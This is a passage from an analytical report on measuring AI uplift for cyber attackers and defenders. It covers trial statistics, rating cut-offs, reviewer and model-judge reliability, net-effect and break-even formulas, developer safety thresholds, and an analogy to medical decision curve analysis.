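| 1 harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% | −6 points |

Across all 25 emails, average accuracy rises from 67.9% to 83.4%, a gain of about 16 points. Bono based part of the analysts' pay on a score that gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. That score rises from 73.3% to 82.6% of the maximum, a gain of 9 points. If only malicious emails count, accuracy falls by 1 point. The analysts did the same work in all three cases, so the measured uplift depends on how much weight the scoring gives a missed attack relative to a false alarm.

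Bono's headline result, a 77% improvement in F1, assumes a different workflow, in which analysts review only the emails that the agent flags as malicious and the agent's classification stands for the rest. With a perfect agent, F1 averages 0.93, compared with 0.53 for analysts without the agent. If the agent finds 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, recall is 0.8 × 0.88, or 70%, compared with 79% without the agent. The improvement in F1 falls to 48%, and the difference in recall is not significant after Bono adjusts for experience.

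Most of the time saved depends on the same assumption. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but Bono attributes 83% of that gain to skipping the emails the agent had cleared. When analysts reviewed the whole queue, the time per email fell by only 11%, which was not significant.

Analysts using the agent scored lower than the agent alone. On the original emails, the agent alone had an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for analysts using it. At the assumed accuracy of 80%, the agent alone scores 0.80 and the analysts 0.77. The analysts caught some of the agent's false alarms but also rejected some of its correct warnings.

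### Setting the attack and defense trials side by side

RAND's trial and Microsoft's phishing trial both report changes in success rates, so an analyst can try to put them in the same units.

| Effect size | Attack: novices on RAND's easiest chain | Defense: malicious emails the agent had identified |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | +18 points | +6 points |
| Odds ratio | Requires both completion rates | 1.6 |
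| Speed | 2.2 times as fast, among those who finished | 6.5 times as many found per minute, under the agent-first procedure |
| Precision and F1 | No counterpart | Precision from 42% to 100%, F1 from 0.53 to 0.93, under the agent-first procedure |

The difference in success rates can be computed for both. RAND's summary gives the 18-point difference but not the two completion rates, which are needed to calculate an odds ratio, a converted standardized difference or Cohen's h.

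The attack trial has no equivalent of precision or F1, because an analyst can wrongly flag a harmless email, while an attack chain contains no harmless targets that a participant should leave alone. The speed ratios are not equivalent either, because one describes how quickly successful participants finished and the other includes the benefit of a shorter queue.

Even the two differences in the first row count very different events. RAND's successes are people completing a long attack within eight hours, and Microsoft's are emails that analysts classify in about a minute each. Whether attack or defense shows the larger gain also depends on which results one compares. In the table, the gain for attack is 12 points larger. But technical participants gained only 5 points on the same attack chain, and analysts gained 21 points on the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, so comparing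 those two results makes the gain for defense 16 points larger.

The groups also used different AI systems. RAND's participants used general chatbots that sometimes refused to help, while Microsoft's analysts had an agent built for their task. A gap between the trials' results could come from the AI system, the people or the task, and subtracting one result from the other would not show how much each contributed.

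### What counts as an acceptable rating

Researchers often ask reviewers to rate incident reports, because a grader can't test a report by running it, as with an exploit. These ratings measure uplift only if they can be compared with ratings of work done without the AI system. *SherAgent* (2026), for example, describes an AI system for investigating attacks, which ten practitioners rated 4.3 out of 5 on average. All ten already checked the system's results as part of their daily work, and they gave no matching ratings to investigations done without it.

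Even with a comparison, the result depends on how the analyst handles the scale. Many studies avoid averaging ordinal ratings by reporting the share rated acceptable (4 or above), but the choice of cut-off can reverse the result.

Suppose reviewers rate 100 incident reports written without AI and 100 written with it.

| Rating | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
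| 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |

With a cut-off of 4, AI raises the share of acceptable reports from 40% to 50%, an uplift of 10 points. With a cut-off of 3, the share rises from 70% to 85%, an uplift of 15 points. But with a cut-off of 5, it falls from 25% to 10%. In this example AI leads to fewer bad reports but also fewer excellent ones, as might happen if people lightly edit a competent draft instead of writing their own.

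If AI also raised the success rate on an attack task by 12 points, defense would gain more than offense with a cut-off of 3 and less with a cut-off of 4. The average rating rises from 3.25 to 3.40, but it would fall if the top grade were labeled 7 instead of 5. The probability of superiority, which uses only the order of the ratings, is 54% in favor of AI, but it doesn't show the drop in excellent reports.

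Real ratings can cross in the same way. For each of 75 AI drafts, Kramer and colleagues asked analysts how much detail they had to add and how much they had to correct factual errors. The table shows how many drafts count as deficient at each cut-off.

| Correction needed | Missing details | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least a little | 54 | 44 |
| At least somewhat | 32 | 33 |
| At least quite a bit | 20 | 20 |
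| A great deal | 7 | 10 |

Missing details are more common than factual errors if any correction counts, but less common if only major corrections count. The gap at the strictest cut-off is three drafts, which could easily be chance. Still, a developer deciding which problem to fix first would choose differently at the loosest and strictest cut-offs.

### Agreement between reviewers, and drift

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) developed a checklist for reports from security operations centers by reviewing guidelines and interviewing 15 practitioners. Two people, each with more than seven years of experience, then used it to score ten real reports on a five-point scale. For just over 60% of the checklist items, they agreed on whether the report met the requirement.

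Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each say yes half the time would agree on 50% of yes-or-no judgments by chance. If they agree on 60%, kappa is 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Random errors by reviewers make uplift look smaller. Suppose a reviewer correctly recognizes 80% of acceptable reports and 80% of unacceptable ones. If AI raises the true share of acceptable reports from 40% to 60%, the reviewer will accept 44% without AI and 56% with it, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 12. In general,

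measured uplift = true uplift × (share of good reports accepted + share of bad reports rejected − 1)

If a reviewer makes errors at the same rates for participants with and without AI, those errors can make the measured benefit of AI smaller than the real one. A program that checks whether an exploit worked makes few such errors. Comparing attack scores from such a program with defense scores from a reviewer can therefore show an advantage for attack even if AI helped both equally.

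The same person's standards can also change over time. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 59 people rated the same flaws again after nine months, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. The 59 participants came from an original group of 196, according to *Consistency of CVSS*, the project's page at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg.

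Such drift would distort a trial if reviewers rated the reports written without AI first and the AI-assisted ones months later. The scores could miss a real improvement if reviewers had become stricter by then, or show a false one if they had become more lenient. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing both kinds of report in one session, not telling reviewers which reports were AI-assisted, and having them rate some reports twice.

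Hiding from reviewers whether AI helped write a text takes more than removing a label. In Google's experiment, AI-assisted summaries had a median length of 345 characters, against 264 for the original human ones, so length could give a reviewer a clue. Reviewers can also guess wrong; one analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written.

### Language models as reviewers

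Rating hundreds of reports takes a lot of expert time, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. SecRespond, for example, uses one to rate investigations of hacked servers. A model can apply the same instructions to every report, but it may still make the same errors repeatedly.

Okada and colleagues compared model ratings with those of experienced practitioners. When they simply gave a model their checklist, practitioners found its feedback "largely superficial" and too indirect to act on. The researchers then built a system that combines a quick overall judgment with a closer reading. For each checklist item, the system identifies specific points to confirm in the report, such as whether the timing of unusual network traffic matches a maintenance notice. Its ratings were closer to those of veteran practitioners than were the ratings from two existing methods.

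That result supports using the system for reports like the ones in the study, but it does not show that the ratings are correct. If experienced people often disagree, a model can match one of them closely and still differ from another. Practitioners can also make the same mistake, such as rewarding a confident conclusion that the evidence does not support, and a model that imitates them will probably repeat it.

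For uplift, a judge's errors matter most when they differ between the AI-assisted and unassisted groups. A model that gives higher ratings to fluent or longer writing would favor AI-assisted reports even if they contained no more correct facts. Researchers can check for this by having people verify the facts in a random sample of reports from each group, without telling them which reports involved AI. If the judge overrates one group more than the other, the measured uplift is off by the difference.

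## When offensive and defensive uplift can be netted

Subtracting offensive uplift from defensive uplift would not show whether AI did more good than harm, even if trials measured both perfectly, because a percentage point of uplift does not always have the same consequences. Ten extra points on an attack that criminals try every day matter more than ten on one they never use.

### The net-effect formula

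Netting requires the number of uses and the value of a success on each side:

net effect = n_D × v_D × (defensive uplift) − n_A × v_A × (offensive uplift)

Here n_D and n_A are the number of times defenders and attackers, respectively, use AI for the task in a given period. v_D is the value of one defensive success and v_A is the harm from one offensive success, both in the same unit, such as dollars of loss. Uplift has to be a difference in success rates, because multiplying an odds ratio or a standardized difference by the number of uses does not give the number of extra successes.

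In the earlier example, AI added 15 points on defense and 10 on attack, or 150 defensive successes and 100 offensive ones with 1,000 uses on each side. Defense comes out ahead only if one defensive success is worth more than 100/150, or 0.67, of one offensive success. This is the break-even exchange rate:

break-even v_D / v_A = (n_A × offensive uplift) / (n_D × defensive uplift)

If attackers make ten times as many attempts as defenders, the break-even rate rises to 6.7, although neither measured uplift has changed.

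With equal offensive and defensive use, the break-even exchange rate is offensive uplift divided by defensive uplift, so errors in the two compound. If offensive uplift is between 5 and 15 points and defensive uplift is between 10 and 20, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.5. If offensive uplift is positive and defensive uplift is zero or negative, no exchange rate puts defense ahead.

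### What test scores leave out

Test scores do not measure how often people will attempt a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI is contributing to faster and larger cyberattacks, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown. Recorded attacks may have increased partly because defenders detect more of them.

AI can also change n_A. The central argument of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) is that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected many poorly defended companies. Suppose an attack on a small firm would bring in $2,000 on average but costs $5,000 in skilled labor, so no rational criminal attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even if its success rate stays the same. A test of success rates would then show zero uplift while the number of break-ins rose.

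When the number of uses changes, the extra successes are

n_1 × p_1 − n_0 × p_0

where n_0 and p_0 are the number of attempts and the success rate without AI, and n_1 and p_1 are the same quantities with it. If attack attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000 while the success rate rises from 5% to 15%, successful attacks rise from 50 to 750. Multiplying the 10-point uplift by the original 1,000 attempts would count only 100 of the 700 extra successes.

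A patch protects only the people who install it. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A benchmark gives full credit for a patch that most customers will install late or never.

Bounty awards and stolen sums put prices on some successes, but they do not measure what a repair is worth to society. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) argues that this is because finding a flaw has value only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. The paper studies Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 for defensive work. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure.

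As a rough estimate, if only 1.4% of repairs prevent harm, and each of those prevents one break-in, the average repair prevents 0.014 break-ins. If each of those prevents 1,000 break-ins, because many organizations run the same software, the average is 14. The break-even rates of 0.67 and 6.7 both lie between these values, so an analyst who knew only the 1.4% could not tell whether offense or defense gained more.

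### How each side changes the other's results

The formula adds attack and defense as if they were independent, but a defender's repair can make an attacker's discovery useless. Murphy and Stone summarize a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment on both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple version of their argument starts with a program that has 100 flaws. If the attacker finds a share a of them and the defender independently finds and fixes a share d, then

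flaws the attacker can use = 100 × a × (1 − d)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker is left with 9 it can use. If AI raises both shares to 20%, the attacker has 16. But if AI raises both shares from 80% to 90%, the number of usable flaws falls from 16 to 9. Subtracting defensive uplift from offensive uplift gives zero in both cases, even though the attacker gains seven usable flaws in the first and loses seven in the second. Real programs keep changing, which adds new flaws, so defenders may never reach the range where equal progress helps them.

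Project Glasswing provides evidence from real software. Firms with access to the model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk interprets this as a sign that the firms found flaws attackers had not yet discovered.

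The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if attacks do not. If a firm goes from 1,000 disclosures to 3,000 and attackers exploit 14 flaws in both periods, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.5%. The extra repairs may still prevent attacks later, which a study of the first months would miss. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches. Because the excluded firms had other AI tools, the comparison measures the value of early access to one model, not of AI as a whole.

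The program also shifted some outside researchers' work toward other companies' code. Researchers who had previously worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They might have found some of the same flaws if the firms had not found them first, so counting only the firms' own discoveries would overstate the gain to their software. It would also miss the benefit to other companies' software.

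### Equal gains in a race

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the same flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The probability that a step succeeds in each week-long round depends on the AI model available. Five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated these probabilities from benchmark results.

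The estimated chance of writing a working exploit in a given week rises from 4% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch in a given week rises from 9% to 31%, also a gain of 22 points. The table shows the average time each side needs for one flaw, calculated from these probabilities, with one week added to the defender's time for shipping the patch.

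| Models available | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview, the attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Patch writing improved by as many points as exploit writing, and the defender's chance of testing a patch successfully improved by 25 points. The defender still goes from slightly ahead to three weeks behind, because more of the defender's time goes to steps the attacker can skip.

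In the full model, which also lets attackers work backward from a published patch, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. But the defender's total losses fall slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units, where one unit is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw nobody has patched. AI progress therefore looks harmful when measured by attack frequency but almost neutral when measured by damage. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.47 units.

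Landolt and colleagues can net offensive and defensive uplift because their model scores both by the same damage, so they don't have to convert between patches and exploits. They still had to assume how much damage an attack causes and try a range of costs for delaying a release. They also used a language model's estimates of the success probabilities rather than measurements. Giving defenders the AI model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws that reflected disagreement among the simulated experts.

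### Rare, very large losses

An average v_A can also hide where the harm comes from. Suppose AI prevents $15 million a year in losses from ordinary break-ins and causes $1 million in losses from new ones. It also creates a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $1 billion, which adds an expected loss of $10 million a year. The expected net benefit is $4 million a year.

AI would produce a net benefit of $14 million in 99 years out of 100 and, because of a large attack, a net loss of $986 million in the other year. Ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no such attack, so an analyst using them would probably overestimate the benefit. The sign of the expected net effect also depends on the yearly chance of the attack, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance is 2% instead of 1%, the expected net effect becomes a loss of $6 million.

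Someone who wants above all to avoid a disaster might reject the AI system even at 1%. In an expected value, many small savings can fully offset one enormous loss, and a government responsible for hospitals and power grids may not accept that trade.

### The dispute over a single figure

The main argument for netting offensive and defensive uplift is that decisions about AI models cannot avoid trading one against the other. A developer that releases a model accepts some offensive uplift in return for some defensive uplift, and one that withholds it gives up both. Stating an exchange rate between the two would at least let others challenge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the policy problem as limiting AI's use in attacks without stifling defensive innovation, and warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools. The think tank CNAS (2025)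 argues that the net advantage varies across tools and that policymakers can measure and shape it.

Opponents doubt that any single quantity would answer the question. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows that writers use "offense-defense balance" for several things:

- how strongly technology encourages countries to attack
- how much attackers and defenders spend
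- how much damage attacks cause
- how much one country can coerce another
- how much inconvenience security imposes, such as having to remember thirty passwords

Measuring the offense-defense balance by spending and by damage can give opposite results. If companies double their security budgets and suffer half as many losses, the balance has shifted toward offense when measured by spending but toward defense when measured by damage. Even a single quantity can be hard to estimate. Lohn notes that published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

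Lohn concludes that defining a single offense-defense balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable," but still thinks it useful to ask how AI will shift its various aspects. That favors measuring uplift over declaring that offense or defense has the advantage. Heldt and colleagues' warning about uncalibrated scores applies even within one experiment, before anyone combines such different outcomes.

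When v is measured in dollars of loss, the net-effect formula addresses only the damage meaning. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. If a large technology firm saves $10 million while a thousand small companies lose $9,000 each, the total is still positive.

### Why equal capabilities may favor attackers

Some researchers predict which side AI will help more without calculating a net figure. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) forecasts that AI will help attackers more in the short term, based on attackers' structural advantages, the economics of attacks, and defensive capabilities that also help attackers. For example, a tool that detects flaws can search a victim's software, and one that generates patches and tests can also help generate exploits. In Balassone and colleagues' Attack/Defense contests, however, defenders patched flaws more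 often than attackers broke in, although this lead disappeared under stricter definitions of defense.

If AI raises the share of flaws an agent can find by 20 percentage points, that gain belongs in both the offensive and defensive terms of the formula, because attackers and defenders can both use it. Labeling every detection test "defense" would leave the harm out of the calculation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that an attack usually takes several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice it. This is the counterpart to the common claim that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. If each action has an independent 10% chance of being detected, defenders will catch a ten-step attack about 65% of the time. Tests on networks without active defenders leave out this chance of detection.

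The forecast also depends on the period it covers. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favor attackers in the near term, because AI can readily shorten the work of finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Coordinating a response across teams and maintaining complex systems are harder to speed up. Over a longer period, the report sees a possible advantage for defenders, who could use AI to monitor and repair their own systems continuously. A net figure for 2027 could therefore have a different sign from one for 2035, and an analyst would have to choose how much weight to give later benefits.

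The National Academies reach this judgment by comparing how attackers and defenders work, not by subtracting scores. They report that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive cyber tasks.

### How AI developers count defensive benefits

AI companies could set an exchange rate between offensive and defensive uplift in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks, but the thresholds they publish do not include one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that companies must weigh the benefits their models give defenders. Yet the cyber thresholds it lists for six member companies, as of January 2026, are almost entirely about attack. Typical conditions are that a model substantially helps people with little expertise carry out serious attacks,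 or completes an attack with no human help.

One of Meta's thresholds partly accounts for defense. It applies when AI can find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. The same attack capability could therefore cross the threshold or not, depending on how fast defenders work. But the threshold does not specify how many flaws defenders would have to fix to make up for one that attackers exploit.

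OpenAI's process centers on the risk that remains after safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group assesses this risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. The announcement acknowledged that such models can both strengthen defense and enable attacks, but the "critical" threshold concerns what the model can do in an attack.

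Anthropic comes closer to a net test. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, the company uses regular risk reports to assess both overall and marginal risk and to give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy models.

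Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools people already have. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI, 13% with existing public models and 15% with a new model. The new model's marginal uplift is 2 percentage points, although its uplift compared with no AI is 10. Amazon's cyber threshold similarly counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research and tools.

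Marginal uplift, the gain over models that are already public, is the right measure for deciding on a single release, provided that attack and defense use the same baseline. If a new model raises attack success by 2 points over public models and defense success by 1 point, from 74% to 75%, the break-even exchange rate is 2, meaning that each point of defense must offset 2 points of attack. The rate is 0.67 when the baseline is no AI at all. Subtracting the marginal attack uplift of 2 points from the 15-point defense uplift over no AI would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

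Marginal arguments are weak because small increases add up. Five releases that each add 2 points to attack success add 10 points together, even if each developer correctly describes its own contribution as small. Assessing overall risk alongside marginal risk can catch this. The Frontier Model Forum treats cumulative uplift across many novice attackers as an open question, and leaves decisions about acceptable trade-offs to a wider group that includes security experts and policymakers.

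Thresholds based on attack alone can still make sense if crossing them triggers safeguards, not necessarily a ban. Restricting access affects offensive and defensive use unequally. In the example with ten times as many attack attempts, if vetting users keeps 60% of defensive uses but only 10% of offensive ones, the break-even exchange rate falls from 6.7 to 1.1. A net figure for unrestricted release would not show that restricted access is an option.

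Vetting can exclude smaller organizations, which may lack the staff to meet the requirements. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to a few selected organizations. No capability test measures how many small companies lose access, which is part of n_D.

### How medicine states its exchange rate

Doctors who decide which patients need a biopsy face a similar problem, because they have to weigh finding a cancer against performing an unnecessary procedure. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which states the exchange rate openly. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

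net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of patients with cancer who are referred for biopsy based on a test, FP is the number without cancer who are referred, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold p_t is the lowest risk of cancer at which a patient would choose a biopsy.

That choice implies the exchange rate between missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. Among 100 men who each have a 20% risk, on average 20 have cancer and 80 do not. A man in this group who is undecided about a biopsy considers 20 missed cancers as bad as 80 unnecessary biopsies. One missed cancer therefore counts as much as four unnecessary biopsies, so the formula gives each unnecessary biopsy a weight of 0.25.

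Vickers and colleagues used data from 740 men, 192 of whom had prostate cancer. The table compares biopsying all the men with biopsying only those flagged by an invented test, which flags 150 of the men with cancer and 200 of the others. Net benefit is the number of cancers found per 100 men, after a deduction for unnecessary biopsies.

| Threshold | One missed cancer counts as | Biopsy everyone | Invented test |
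|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 unnecessary biopsies | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 4 unnecessary biopsies | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| 40% | 1.5 unnecessary biopsies | −23.4 | 2.3 |

The test is clearly better at 20% and 40%, while biopsying everyone is slightly better at 10%. Vickers and colleagues considered 10% to 40% a reasonable range because a threshold of 50% would imply that an unnecessary biopsy is as bad as a missed cancer, which few men would accept. Their statistical model did better than biopsying everyone or no one across the likely thresholds, so they could recommend it without settling on one exchange rate.

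The method also works when the absolute values of the outcomes are unknown, as they are in most applications, because it needs only their ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, writes the weight as the loss from a false positive divided by the profit from a true positive. The choice of threshold range is still a judgment. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* evaluates screening for opioid misuse at thresholds from 5% to 50%, so one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms at the lowest threshold and one at the highest.

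Security analysts could use the same open exchange rate and range, but they lack some of doctors' advantages. The patient who risks an unnecessary biopsy also stands to benefit from an early diagnosis, so the doctor can ask them about the trade-off. With AI, a software company may benefit while a stranger loses the money in their bank account. Attackers also adapt by moving to easier targets, while tumors do not change their behavior when a hospital adopts a new test.

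### Ways to report the result

An analyst who measures an uplift of 15 points for defense and 10 for attack could publish one net figure. If each side uses the model 1,000 times and one successful defense offsets one successful attack, the net benefit would be equivalent to offsetting 50 successful attacks. The figure is easy to use in a decision, but a reader who sees only "+50" cannot tell that it assumes equal use and one-for-one offsetting.

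Publishing the offensive and defensive uplifts separately avoids having to assume how much one is worth relative to the other. This suits a test report because testers usually don't know how often people will use the model or what each success is worth. Readers may still subtract the figures themselves, so the report should name the endpoints and baselines and explain that a one-point gain in offense and a one-point gain in defense have different consequences.

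An analyst can calculate a break-even exchange rate without choosing v_D or v_A. The result is a specific claim that readers can dispute, such as "Defense comes out ahead if one repair is worth more than 0.67 of a break-in." The rate still depends on an assumed ratio of attack to defense attempts, so the analyst should report it for several ratios.

A range of weights lets readers see whether the uncertainty matters. The table gives the net effect in successful attacks per 1,000 defensive uses.

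| One defensive success is worth | Equal use | Ten times as many attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of an attack | −70 | −970 |
| 1 attack | +50 | −850 |
| 5 attacks | +650 | −250 |
| 10 attacks | +1,400 | +500 |

If everyone involved agrees that a repair is worth between 1 and 5 attacks, the net result favors defense across that range when attack and repair attempts are equally common, and offense when attack attempts are ten times as common. They would not need to agree on an exact value, but they would need evidence about how often models are used for each. If the plausible range is 0.2 to 10, the net result could favor either side in both cases, and more precise benchmark scores would not help.

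Netting offensive and defensive uplift is easiest to justify when both affect the same outcome, such as the number of break-ins on a network that has both AI attackers and AI defenders. Otherwise, it is justified only if the net figure keeps the same sign across all plausible exchange rates between offense and defense and all plausible levels of use. An analyst who publishes a net figure should report the worst plausible loss separately, because a weighted average does not show a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack, whatever weights are chosen.
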